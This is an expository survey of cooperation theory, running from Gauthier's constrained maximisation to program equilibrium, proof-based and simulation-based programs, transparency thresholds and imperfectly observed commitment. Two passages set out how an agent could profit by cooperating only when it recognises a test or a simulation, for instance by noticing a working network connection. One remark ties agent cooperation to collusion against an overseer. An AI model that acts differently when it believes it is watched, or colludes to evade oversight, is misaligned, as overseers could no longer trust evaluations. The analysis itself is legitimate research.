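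Sobel has argued that constrained maximisers would fail to cooperate even in some two-person dilemmas. One difficulty is that mutual cooperation is not always the best a pair can do. In the usual game, it gives each agent 2, while tossing a coin to decide which of them defects would give each 1.5 on average. If the payoff for exploiting a cooperator rises from 3 to 5, the coin toss gives 2.5, and two rational bargainers would agree on that. Strangers may be unable to carry out this bargain because they have no coin that both can see. As Sugden notes, Gauthier lets a constrained maximiser settle for a joint strategy whose results are "sufficiently close" to the ideal bargain. Two agents that disagree about what is close enough may not cooperate at all, even though both would gain.

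### Whether it is rational to act on the disposition

Parfit mainly objects to the last step of the argument. He grants that having a disposition could be in an agent's interest, and that acquiring it could be rational, but denies that acting on it must then be rational.

Parfit imagines a robber who threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man sensibly takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that threats no longer work on him. But under the drug he beats his children because he loves them, and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. These acts achieve nothing, since the robber saw him take the drug and knows its effects. By Gauthier's principle they are still rational, because they come from an advantageous disposition. Parfit finds it very hard to believe that such acts are rational.

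Gauthier's argument also faces a problem about when a disposition must benefit the agent. He first held that it is rational to act on any disposition one had good reason to acquire. Parfit replied with the case of a man who has made himself ignore threats and then faces one that will kill him if he ignores it. Gauthier then required that the agent still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made its life go better. Parfit argues that Gauthier must also require the disposition to benefit the agent at the time it acts.

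Much of Gauthier's argument would fail if agents could change their dispositions quickly and in secret. Being trustworthy benefits an agent while others are deciding whether to deal with it. Once another party is relying on its promise, the agent would do better to lose the disposition, if only for a moment. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if the other player has already recognised the agent as constrained and settled on cooperating, the agent can raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by dropping the constraint and defecting.

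Dean (1997), in *A Defence Of Constrained Maximization*, replies that a policy is rational because following it best achieves the agent's aim, not because the agent once had reason to choose it. He finds it perverse to say that the best policy for a situation becomes wrong when that situation arises. He also observes that a constrained maximiser gets a chance to exploit its partner only if the partner has misjudged what it will do. Straightforward maximisers, by contrast, both defect even when they predict each other perfectly.

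Parfit reports a further objection from Shelly Kagan. Gauthier started from the standard theory, on which an act is rational if it is best for the agent, and argued from it that agents should accept his own theory instead. But the two theories conflict, so if the standard theory is true, Gauthier's is false, and if the standard theory is false, it can't support Gauthier's. Dean answers that the theories conflict only over choices that other agents respond to. An agent can choose its policy before it meets anyone, and the standard theory could be right about that choice even if Gauthier's is right overall.

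McClennen's reply, which he calls resolute choice, removes the conflict between the act and what the agent wants when it acts. A resolute agent still prefers defecting alone to mutual cooperation when it considers the outcomes by themselves. But once it has adopted a plan with a partner it knows to be rational, it prefers to carry out the plan, so it never acts against its preferences among the available acts. McClennen concedes that most theorists consider it a defect for preferences to shift with context, but argues that such preferences are rational where they are useful. His account fits an agent that comes to prefer keeping to its plan. It is less clear how it helps an agent that reaches the moment of choice without that preference and sees that it could get 3 by defecting.

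Parfit accepts that an agent should acquire the advantageous disposition if it can, even on the standard theory, so he and Gauthier disagree only about how to judge the acts that follow. The agents' payoffs depend on what each agent will do at the last moment and whether the other can tell, not on how those acts are judged.

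## Programs that read each other's code

People have to infer each other's dispositions from outward signs, and they can change their minds at the last moment. Computer programs can avoid both problems, because a program can read another's complete code before acting, and its own code determines what it does. Researchers have used this setting to prove when responsive policies lead to cooperation and when they don't.

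### The program game

Any game, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, can be turned into a program game, in which each player submits a program without seeing the other player's. A computer gives each program the other's text, and each program then outputs an action, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma is to cooperate or defect. The players receive the payoffs that the original game assigns to those two actions. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, meaning a pair of programs such that neither player could get a higher payoff by submitting a different one.

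Tennenholtz (2004) introduced the term "program equilibrium" in a paper of the same name. He started from John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a list of instructions and a file that programs can read and compare. Players keep all their options in the program game, since they can still submit a program that ignores its input and always defects. Every program must eventually output an action, which Tennenholtz guarantees by using a language without loops.

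The players still choose at the same time and only once. Neither program observes the other's action, only the text that will produce it.

### Cooperating only with an exact copy

The simplest cooperative program, which we can call the copy-checker, cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Preston McAfee described such a program in 1984, and Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, described another. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in *Program equilibrium*, credit Howard with the idea and Tennenholtz with making it precise. To make the comparison, the program needs a copy of its own text. The computer can supply one, or the programmer can use a known trick for writing programs that reproduce their own text.

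Suppose both players submit the copy-checker. The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If one player submits anything else, the texts differ and the other player's copy-checker defects. The player who deviated then gets 1 if its new program defects and 0 if it cooperates. Both payoffs are less than 2, so neither player gains by deviating, and the pair is a program equilibrium.

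Tennenholtz extended this method to other games and outcomes. The players put into their common program a strategy for each of them and a punishment for each possible deviator. If all the texts match, each program plays its part. If one player's text differs, the others play whatever holds that player's payoff down the most. This gives each player i a punishment level, also called its minimax value:

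vᵢ = the minimum, over the others' strategies, of the most that i can get in reply.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the worst a player can do to the other is defect. The best reply is to defect too, so the punishment level is 1.

Tennenholtz's result is a folk theorem, a name taken from similar results about repeated games. A set of payoffs can occur in a program equilibrium exactly when the players can produce it by choosing their strategies independently and it gives every player at least its punishment level. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, no program equilibrium gives a player less than 1, because a program that always defects secures at least that much.

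The theorem also allows many unequal outcomes. Caspar Oesterheld, a computer scientist who has worked on several of these programs, gave an example in an interview with Filan (2026), *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*. One player's program always cooperates and the other's cooperates only 60% of the time. With the payoffs used here, the first player gets 1.2 and the second 2.4. The first player accepts this because submitting any other program would trigger defection and yield at most 1. The arrangement would hold even if the second player's program cooperated only 50% of the time, with payoffs of 1 and 2.5. The theorem therefore does not determine which terms the players will settle on.

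### One changed character

The copy-checker depends on both players submitting exactly the same text. If one version has an extra space, both programs defect and each player gets 1. Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that a comment with no effect on what the program does is enough to cause this. Writing one version in Python and the other in C++ also causes it. Oesterheld's example is a player who writes "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate", which is the same rule with the words in a different order.

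These programs are responsive, and each can read the other's text and rely on it. They fail only the compatibility condition. Two different copy-checkers are not in equilibrium, since either player could raise their payoff from 1 to 2 by submitting the other's exact text. But if both players do this at once, they swap programs, and the programs defect again. Players who can talk beforehand can agree on a text, but people who write complicated programs at different times, without knowing of each other, can hardly do so.

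A programmer could add a list of other acceptable texts. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, object that someone then has to work out in advance which programs belong on the list, and that the program defects against any program left off it. Checking the opponent's code for a few signs of cooperation is easier but unsafe. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many programs searched their opponent's code for particular words. He thinks the winning program contained such words and defected anyway.

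### Commitments that refer to each other

Code is only one way to make a commitment that depends on someone else's. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) defines a conditional commitment device as anything a player can choose in advance that fixes that player's action against each device the other player might choose. A contract, a published price guarantee and a lawyer with firm instructions can all be such devices.

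Their example is a divorcing couple whose choices form a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each spouse can hire a flexible lawyer, who cooperates with other flexible lawyers and is aggressive towards everyone else, or a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive. A spouse can also come without a lawyer and privately choose whether to cooperate or be aggressive. If the other spouse hires a flexible lawyer, hiring one too gives a payoff of 2, and every other option gives 1 or 0. Against a tough lawyer or an aggressive spouse, a flexible lawyer gets 1, the highest payoff available. Against an unrepresented spouse who cooperates, a flexible lawyer gets 3. Hiring a flexible lawyer is therefore never worse than the alternatives, and both spouses doing so is an equilibrium. The two lawyers can differ in other ways, but each must know the other's type.

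Kalai and colleagues require each commitment device to respond to the other device, not to the action that results from it. If two shops both advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's actual price by $50, no pair of prices can satisfy both promises. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who both commit to matching the other's action leave the outcome open, like two of Gauthier's constrained maximisers. If one commits to matching and the other to doing the opposite, no outcome satisfies both commitments. A promise to match the price printed in the competitor's advertisement avoids these problems, because anyone can read that price before working out what either shop will charge.

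With suitable devices, the players of any two-person game can reach every pair of payoffs that gives each at least its punishment level. This includes payoffs that require a joint lottery, which Tennenholtz's theorem leaves out. In one of Kalai and colleagues' games, each player can fight or relinquish. Each gets 2 if both fight and 0 if both relinquish. If only one fights, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. When both fight independently with the same probability, each can expect at most 3.125. Tossing a coin to decide which one fights gives each 5 on average. The players' devices can conduct this lottery together, without a coin that both players can see. Each player picks a number at random and the combination decides the result, so neither can bias it alone. Two constrained maximisers who would both gain from a coin toss could use the same method.

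In the lawyers' case, someone has already sorted the devices into types. Separately written programs haven't been sorted this way, so a program has to work out what unfamiliar programs will do in order to cooperate with them.

### Simulation

A program can find out what its opponent will do by running the opponent's code with its own code as the input. If it then copies the result, it rewards cooperation and punishes defection, however the opponent's code is written. But when two such programs meet, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on without end, so neither ever outputs an action.

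In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) found a simple remedy. His program cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program and copies the resulting action.

When two simulators meet, the first runs the second with probability 1 − ε, the simulated second runs the first with probability 1 − ε, and so on. The chance of a chain at least n simulations deep is therefore

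(1 − ε)ⁿ,

which approaches 0 as n grows, so the chain ends with probability 1. Its average depth is (1 − ε)/ε. With ε = 0.1, that is 9 simulations, and fewer than 1 chain in 200 goes deeper than 50.

A simulator can end the chain only by cooperating, so the innermost program always cooperates. Every other program copies the action of the program it ran, so two simulators cooperate every time, not just with probability ε.

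To see whether deviating pays, suppose that an opponent cooperates with probability q. The simulator cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, the simulator's cooperation is worth 2 to the opponent and the opponent's own cooperation costs it 1, so the opponent expects

1 + 2[ε + (1 − ε)q] − q = 1 + 2ε + q(1 − 2ε).

If ε is below 1/2, the opponent's payoff rises with q, so its best reply is to always cooperate and get 2. With ε = 0.1, an opponent that always defects gets only 1.2.

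Against a program that always defects, the simulator gets 1 − ε instead of 1, because it sometimes cooperates without simulating its opponent. A smaller ε reduces this loss but makes the chains of simulations longer. At ε = 0.01, the loss is 0.01 and the average depth is 99.

Oesterheld compares the simulator to tit-for-tat. The immediate cooperation corresponds to the first round of a repeated game, and each simulation corresponds to the previous round. Tit-for-tat sustains cooperation if the chance of another round is at least 1/2, and the same threshold applies to the simulator's chance of another simulation, 1 − ε. The simulator can thus sustain cooperation in a single meeting, without repeated play. An opponent can't profit by cooperating only in simulations, as long as it can't tell from its input whether it is being simulated.

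### More than two players

This program works poorly with more than two players. With three, each simulation starts 2(1 − ε) more on average, which is greater than one when ε is below 1/2, so the simulations can multiply forever. A program could instead simulate one opponent at random, but then it may be unable to identify which opponent to punish.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, construct a game with this problem. If all three players cooperate, each gets 6. Player 2 can get 11 by defecting alone. Player 1 can take 3 away from player 2, and player 3 can withhold another 3 by defecting too. Player 2 still gains from defecting unless both punish it, which leaves it with 5. But if player 1's program runs player 2's and finds that it defects, player 2 might be defecting for its own gain or might only be punishing player 3.

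Their solution uses a sequence of random numbers that all the programs can read. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, it acts at once. Otherwise it runs all the programs, including itself, on shortened versions of the sequence. Every simulated program has a lower count, so the simulations can never go deeper than the original count. The results of the simulations form the history of an imaginary repeated game, which a program can use to identify who defected first.

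Cooper and colleagues prove that a folk theorem holds for any number of players with such a shared sequence, covering every feasible set of payoffs that gives each player strictly more than its punishment level. The result still holds without shared randomness if each player's payoff is a sum of separate effects of each player's action, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma used here. But they also prove that without shared randomness, programs that only simulate each other cannot in general reach every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem. Which outcomes they can reach is an open question.

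### Proof

A program can also predict its opponent by reasoning about the opponent's code without running it. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study a program we can call the strict prover. It searches all proofs of up to k characters for one that the opponent will cooperate with it, and defects unless it finds one. Barasz and colleagues had analysed a version without the length limit, and credit Vladimir Slepnev with first showing that it cooperates with itself.

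The strict prover cooperates only after proving that its opponent will cooperate, so if the prover's proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit it. It also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, provided k is large enough for the short proof required.

Two strict provers cooperate with each other when k is large. This is harder to see, because each needs a proof that the other will cooperate, which depends on whether the other finds a proof about the first. The dependence looks like the endless chain again, so one would expect both searches to reach their limit and both programs to defect. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science students and faculty, around 95% predicted defection.

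The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Let C be any statement, and write □C for "there is a proof of C". The theorem applies to formal systems that include basic arithmetic:

If the system can prove that □C implies C, then it can prove C.

By Löb's theorem, a system can prove "if there is a proof of C, then C" only when it can also prove C. Even a trustworthy system therefore cannot prove this for every C, because if it could do so for 0 = 1, it could also prove that 0 = 1.

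For two strict provers, let C be the statement that both cooperate. Anyone can see from their code that □C implies C: if there is a proof that both cooperate, each program finds it and cooperates. That is the condition in Löb's theorem, so there is a proof of C. Ignoring the length limit for now, the argument behind the theorem runs as follows:

1. Construct a sentence Ψ that is equivalent to "if Ψ has a proof, then both programs cooperate". Logicians have a standard method for constructing such sentences, much like the trick for writing a program that reproduces its own text.
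2. Suppose Ψ has a proof. Then the system can prove the equivalent statement, that both programs cooperate if Ψ has a proof. By checking the proof of Ψ, it can also prove that Ψ has one. Putting these together gives a proof that both programs cooperate. So □Ψ implies □C.
3. The programs' code guarantees that □C implies C. So □Ψ implies C.
4. But "□Ψ implies C" is equivalent to Ψ itself. Steps 1 to 3 have therefore proved Ψ.
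5. Since Ψ has a proof, step 3 gives C, and both programs cooperate.

The system can carry out all of these steps, so they form the proof that both programs are searching for. Neither program has to cooperate before it has proof that the other will.

A real program can't search through proofs of unlimited length. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, published in final form in 2019. Each step of the argument needs some extra characters, partly to write down the length limit k. But writing k takes only about log k characters, so the extra length grows much more slowly than k, and the whole argument fits within the limit once k is large enough.

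The programs also don't have to be identical. Critch calls a program fair if it cooperates whenever it can find a short enough proof that its opponent cooperates with it, where the limit on proof length is higher for opponents with longer code. He shows that any two fair programs cooperate with each other if their limits are high enough, even if the limits differ. Barasz and colleagues add that the programs can be written in different programming languages and, with some restrictions, use different systems of logic.

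Critch argues that a program logically can't defect while its strict opponent cooperates, because if the program were going to defect, there would have been no valid proof that it cooperates. This is a reply to the objection that a strict prover would do better to defect once its opponent has found the proof. Parfit raised a similar problem about Gauthier's agents, who could drop their disposition at the last moment. Critch's reply holds only for a program that can't change between the search and the choice.

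### The default matters

The proof doesn't depend on cooperation being good, so it still works if we exchange the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout. The
exchange gives a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. This lenient prover never exploits anyone. Yet by the same argument, two lenient provers with large k find a proof that both will defect, and so they do. In both versions, Löb's theorem ensures that the outcome the programs try to prove is the one that occurs.

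Critch and colleagues apply this to organisations. An organisation that cooperates mainly because it doesn't understand its counterpart well enough to predict defection may stop cooperating once both become more transparent. Critch and colleagues recommend adopting stricter rules first. If each organisation's rules then require it to cooperate on learning that the other will, the two could inspect each other and sign a statement that both will cooperate. Those rules would make the statement true. It would not be a contract and would add no enforcement. This part of their argument is informal.

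Critch and colleagues conjectured that when a strict prover meets a lenient one, the strict one defects and the lenient one cooperates, but they could not prove it. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved this for every k in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, and the proof-checking program Lean has verified their proof. They use a system of logic that treats the labels "cooperate" and "defect" alike, so exchanging the labels turns any valid proof into another of the same length. Since each program is the other with the labels exchanged, the two searches succeed or fail together, and the programs take opposite actions. The strict prover never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects.

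The strict prover looks for a proof that the lenient one will cooperate, and the lenient prover looks for a proof that the strict one will defect. Both statements are true, but neither has a proof that fits within the limit. Each program therefore falls back on its default, so the strict prover defects and gets 3, while the lenient one cooperates and gets 0.

Seeing an agent's entire policy is not always enough to predict its choice. For some pairs of programs, nobody knows the outcome even though their code is completely visible. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that cooperates with everyone except one particular lenient prover, which it looks for using a proof search. It cooperates with the strict prover because this search fails. To establish that it will cooperate, the strict prover must find a proof that a search with limit k fails, and that proof must also fit within k. Whether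 such a proof can fit is tied to an open problem about the lengths of proofs.

### Programs built on different methods

A program that cooperates only with programs of its own kind would be of little use to developers who work separately. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, asked what happens when a simulator meets a strict prover. He ignored the length limit, and found that they cooperate. His proof needs only three facts:

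- If there is a proof that the simulator cooperates, the strict prover cooperates, because its code tells it to.
- If the strict prover cooperates, so does the simulator. It either cooperates immediately or runs the strict prover and copies it.
- Therefore, if there is a proof that the simulator cooperates, it does cooperate.

Löb's theorem guarantees that such a proof exists. The strict prover finds it and cooperates, and the simulator copies its move. The programs don't simulate each other endlessly, because the strict prover never runs the simulator.

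Oesterheld also considered two other programs that search for proofs. One, from Critch and colleagues, cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the opponent's. This requirement is weaker than the strict prover's, which is to prove outright that the opponent cooperates. The other, Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot, is designed to avoid cooperating with programs that would cooperate with anyone. It cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent defects against a program that always defects.

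PrudentBot's additional test causes a problem when it plays the simulator, because the simulator cooperates with a constant defector with probability ε. If the test requires certain defection, PrudentBot defects against the simulator, which then mostly defects too. The two cooperate if the test instead passes any opponent that defects against the constant defector with probability at least θ, where θ is no more than 1 − ε. For ε = 0.1, the test must pass an opponent that defects against it 90% of the time.

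With this adjustment, all four programs cooperate with each other, and each pairing is an equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The copy-checker cooperates with none of them. The table shows what each program does against some simple opponents when the search limits are large enough.

| Program | Against an exact copy | Against a reworded copy | Against one that always cooperates | Against one that always defects |
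|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy-checker | Cooperates | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| Simulator | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects with probability 1 − ε |
| Strict prover | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| PrudentBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
| Lenient prover | Defects | Defects | Cooperates | Defects |

This is the best evidence so far that separately built agents can be compatible. The simulator and the strict prover share no code and predict their opponents in different ways, but each rewards the other's cooperation. Still, researchers designed all four programs to cooperate in the same simple game, with the same action labelled as cooperation. Oesterheld told Filan that the field has no formal definition of robustness, only an intuition that harmless differences between programs should not matter. In games with several ways to cooperate,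 it is unclear which differences are harmless, or how severely a program should punish an opponent that defects 5% of the time.

### What the theorems assume

In all these results, each program receives the exact text of the program that will choose the opponent's action. Duclaux and colleagues call this a strong assumption, and they also study programs that have only partial information about each other. In other work, programs receive only a score for how similar they are.

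Even complete code may be hard to use. Cooper and colleagues note that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about what a large neural network will output. A program that simulates its opponent only needs to be able to run the network, but it may have to run it many times. Searching for proofs in alphabetical order takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues reply that a program could try promising proofs first. Two strict provers that start with the known proof of their own cooperation would finish in a fraction of a second. This is easy if someone has already analysed the pair, but much harder otherwise. Ordinary programs that language models write, the subject of *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), are easier to inspect than the models themselves.

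The theorems also assume that the programs stay fixed. A player that could replace its program after the other had read it could show a strict prover and then run a program that always defects. Kalai and colleagues likewise assume that a lawyer will follow the client's original instructions.

Finally, the players must know the payoffs. The copy-checker and the provers never refer to them, but whoever writes these programs needs the payoffs to decide what to count as cooperation and whether a player would gain by deviating. Tennenholtz's punishments require each player to know what would hurt the others most. The limit on the simulator's ε also depends on the payoffs. If cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by b, ε must be below 1 − 1/b. This limit is 1/2 with the payoffs used here and 2/3 with those in Oesterheld's paper, where b is 3. If b is only 1.1, the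 limit is about 0.09, and defecting would be the better reply to a simulator with ε = 0.1.

Even when all these assumptions hold, mutual defection remains an equilibrium. Duclaux and colleagues examined which equilibrium a population would reach if higher-scoring programs became more common. They used eight programs, including the strict and lenient provers and one that always defects, in a Prisoner's Dilemma with slightly different payoffs. Every simulated population that started from a random mixture ended in full cooperation. When they added two more programs, 97.5% of populations did. But in every fully cooperative equilibrium with the original eight programs, each player submits the strict prover at least one-ninth of the time, so a population without it might not reach the same result.

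## What must be visible

Agents from different developers will usually know less about each other than program equilibrium assumes. An agent may be able to question another but not inspect its internals, or may know only which company built it. Duclaux and colleagues extended the theory to such cases and found that cooperation depends on whether an agent could change its action without changing what the other sees.

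### Observation as a map

An observation map specifies what an agent would learn about each policy its counterpart might have. At one extreme, every policy maps to itself, so the agent knows exactly which policy it faces, as in the program game. At the other, every policy maps to the same observation, so the agent learns nothing. Most maps lie in between and give some policies the same observation. The agent can respond only to what it observes, so it can't treat two policies differently if they give the same observation.

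A player has undetectable deviations if it can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the other player but takes whichever action the player prefers in the encounter at hand. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the program game has the same equilibrium outcomes as the original game. (The theorem covers pure equilibria, in which players don't choose at random.) In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the argument runs as follows:

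1. Suppose that two programs are in equilibrium and both cooperate, so each player gets 2.
2. The first player could submit a program that looks the same to the second player's program but defects.
3. The second player's program receives the same input as before, so it still cooperates. The first player now gets 3, which means that the original pair was not in equilibrium.
4. If only one program cooperates, its player gets 0 and could get at least 1 by submitting a program that always defects. That leaves only mutual defection.

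Steps 1 to 3 require only that one player's deviations be undetectable, and step 4 does not require even that. So if one player in the Prisoner's Dilemma can defect unseen, there is no cooperation in any pure equilibrium.

The amount of information matters less than what it is about. Suppose an agent can read 10,000 lines of its counterpart's code, all but the last, which turns the program's decision into an action. The counterpart can still defect unseen. By contrast, the spouses in Kalai and colleagues' divorce example need to know only whether the other's lawyer is flexible or tough. Agents can therefore keep a great deal private. Many cooperative programs can look alike without harm, as long as no defecting program looks like them.

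### How much transparency is enough

The theorem shows that cooperation is impossible in one case, but it doesn't establish how much an agent must see for cooperation to become possible. Duclaux and colleagues studied this question using the eight programs they had already compared under full transparency: the strict and lenient provers, the two unconditional programs, and four that simulate how the opponent treats other programs. Each program gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets −1.

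Each program receives a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's code. The belief assigns a probability to each of the eight programs, with more weight on those that resemble the true opponent. In one version, two programs resemble each other if they act alike against most of the eight, and in the other, if few edits would turn one program's code into the other's. A program cooperates if its belief assigns a total probability of at least α to the programs it would cooperate with if it were certain of facing them, so a higher α makes it more cautious.

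The transparency level t is the average fraction of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that an observation removes. If the opponent is equally likely to be any of eight programs, the uncertainty is 3 bits. At t = 0.5, an observation leaves 1.5 bits on average, about as much as if three programs were equally likely.

Duclaux and colleagues computed the equilibria at 101 levels of transparency and repeated their population simulations at each. The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation is an equilibrium.

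| Caution α | Similarity of behaviour | Similarity of code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The change is abrupt. With beliefs based on behaviour and α = 0.8, every equilibrium at t = 0.47 is mutual defection. At t = 0.48, full cooperation becomes an equilibrium, and every simulated population reaches it. The highest rate of cooperation in equilibrium, averaged over the six caution levels, is 0 at t = 0.1, a third at 0.3, two-thirds at 0.5 and five-sixths at 0.7. It reaches 1 only at full transparency. The simulated populations reach the same rates at these transparency levels.

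Below the thresholds, nearly all populations ended in mutual defection. In three narrow ranges of transparency in the behavioural version, such as 0.34 to 0.37 at α = 0.9, populations instead cycled among four programs and cooperated about 20% of the time. Mutual defection remained an equilibrium at every level of transparency.

At α = 1, even slight doubt prevents full cooperation, because below full transparency an agent always assigns some probability to the unconditional defector. Less caution risks exploitation. The strict prover is safe when it reads its opponent's code, but at α = 0.8 it cooperates even if it assigns a 20% chance to its opponent being a defector.

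These thresholds don't carry over directly to real agents. Nobody could add a ninth program designed to pass for a cooperator, which is what a dishonest developer would try to write. The belief also depends only on the opponent's program, so a program that knew how opponents map to beliefs could often identify its exact opponent from the belief. The eight programs only add up probabilities, so the thresholds partly reflect that simple rule. Two of the pairings also depend on the open problem about proof lengths. If it has the other answer, high transparency still produces full cooperation, but when caution is high, cooperation also appears and then disappears at lower levels of transparency.

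When cooperation between agents would be collusion against an overseer, the same results are a reason to limit what the agents can learn about each other.

### Four kinds of evidence

**Source code** reveals the most about how an agent will act. If an agent's complete code determines its choice, two agents with the same code have the same policy, and a reader who can analyse the code can find any deviation. But the visible code may be only part of what determines the choice. Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, note that treating a language model as a program in this sense means including its architecture, weights, initial prompt and sampling settings. An operator who reveals the weights but not the prompt can add an instruction to defect. Similarly, if the code fetches instructions from its owner at the last moment, a reader can't determine the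 choice from the code alone.

**A published description of the rules** reveals no deviations if it is the only evidence. The operator can publish "cooperates with cooperators" and run any program, so the theorem applies in full. A description is useful only if something connects it to conduct, such as an inspection, a court or the judge in Glass's game.

**A record of past conduct** can't distinguish between policies that act the same way in the recorded cases but differently in the next one. An agent might cooperate in a thousand deals worth $1 and defect in the first one worth $1,000. If it has met only cooperators, its record also can't show whether it would defect against a defector. Even when the next deal is just like the earlier ones, a low defection rate is easy to miss. An agent that defects at random in 1% of its deals has a 37% chance of completing 100 deals without defecting.

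**Answers to test questions** leave an agent free to change what it does on every input outside the test, as Duclaux and colleagues point out. Tests can deter defection only if the agent can't distinguish them from real encounters. Suppose that an agent's counterpart sets one test and then treats the agent as the agent behaved in it. If the agent can't tell the two situations apart, it does best to cooperate in both and get 2. Now suppose that it recognises a test with probability g, cooperates whenever it does, and otherwise defects. It expects

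3g + (1 − g) = 1 + 2g,

which is more than 2 if g is above 1/2. If the agent must pass n tests and recognises each one independently, cheating pays only if gⁿ is above 1/2. Seven tests would then deter an agent that recognises 90% of them. Independence is a generous assumption, though, since a clue that gives away one test may give away the others.

### Joint simulation

Kovarik and colleagues study a way to make the test and the real encounter look the same. They imagine a device that obtains both agents' code, runs the encounter between them and shows the agents the result. They see each other's behaviour but not each other's code.

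A single simulation does not help agents cooperate. The real agents have watched a simulation and the simulated ones have not, so the real agents know that they are real. Nobody will react to what they do, so they defect regardless of what they saw in the simulation, as they would in the known last round of a repeated game.

In the recursive version, the simulated agents also see a simulation, as do the agents inside that one, and so on. Before each new simulation, the device stops the chain with a small probability r, say 1%. The innermost pair acts without seeing anything. The next pair sees what the innermost pair did, and so on out to the real agents, who see every simulated encounter. Only the real agents' actions count towards the payoffs. An agent that has seen five simulations might be real or inside a sixth that others will watch.

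Suppose both agents cooperate unless they have seen a defection. An agent that has seen only cooperation is real with probability r. If it is real, defecting gains it 1. If it is simulated, every pair further out will see the defection and defect too, so the real agent gets 1 instead of 2. Cooperation is therefore at least as good when

(1 − r) × 1 ≥ r × 1, or r ≤ 1/2.

With r = 1%, cooperation yields 2 and defection yields 1.02 on average. Kovarik and colleagues prove that this arrangement is strategically equivalent to an infinitely repeated game in which 1 − r is the chance of another round, which is why the limit is the same as for permanent retaliation.

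The joint device shows both agents the same history, whereas Oesterheld's simulators each run their own simulations. The shared history lets the agents sustain a wider range of outcomes, including some unfair ones. For example, one agent could insist on defecting while the other cooperates whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten.

The arrangement fails if an agent can tell that it is not in a simulation. An agent that notices a working network connection, for example, could cooperate in every simulation and defect outside them, and the device would never show the defection.

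### Errors in observation

Agents may also see another agent's conduct correctly most of the time but occasionally misread it. In economics, *Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995) shows that even slight errors can remove the advantage of moving first. *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example* (Oechssler and Schlag, 1997) presents the argument with small numbers, using firms that choose how much to produce. If we relabel their choices as cooperation and defection, the leader, who moves first, has the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, while the follower just wants to match the leader.

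| | Follower cooperates | Follower defects |
|---|---|---|
| Leader cooperates | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Leader defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the follower sees the leader's action perfectly, the follower matches it. The leader then gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates.

Suppose that the follower sees the wrong action with a small probability ε. If the leader were certain to cooperate, the follower would know that any defection it saw was an error, and would cooperate anyway. But then the leader could defect and get 3. So there is no equilibrium in which the leader is certain to cooperate, however small ε is. In the only pure equilibrium, the leader defects and the follower defects whatever it sees.

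In reply, van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, showed that this conclusion depends on excluding random choices. In the example, there is also an equilibrium in which the leader cooperates with probability 1 − ε. The follower cooperates whenever it sees cooperation. When it sees defection, it defects with probability

1/(2 − 4ε),

which is slightly more than half. A real defection and a mistaken sighting are then equally likely, so the follower is willing to choose at random. Its choice in turn makes cooperating and defecting equally good for the leader. If ε is 1%, the follower defects 51% of the time when it sees defection, and the leader gets about 1.99. The first mover keeps almost all of its advantage. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, found that with many players, too, at least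 one outcome of the error-free game almost always survives approximately when errors are small.

It is less clear which equilibrium players will reach. Van Damme and Hurkens's theory of equilibrium selection favours the cooperative one. Oechssler and Schlag examined several models of learning and evolution, and only one always led to the cooperative equilibrium. In a broad class of models with finite populations, mutual defection prevails in the long run if the population is larger than 1/ε, where ε is the error rate. With 1% errors, that threshold is 100.

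People did better than these models suggest. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998) reports an experiment with payoffs equivalent to those in the table. In each condition, 20 leaders played five rounds, with a new follower each time. With 1% errors, the number of leaders who chose the action labelled here as cooperation rose from 13 in the first round to 19 in the last. With 10% errors, it rose from 7 to 14. Leaders therefore moved towards the equilibrium that van Damme and Hurkens defend as they gained experience, although many began by defecting when errors were common.

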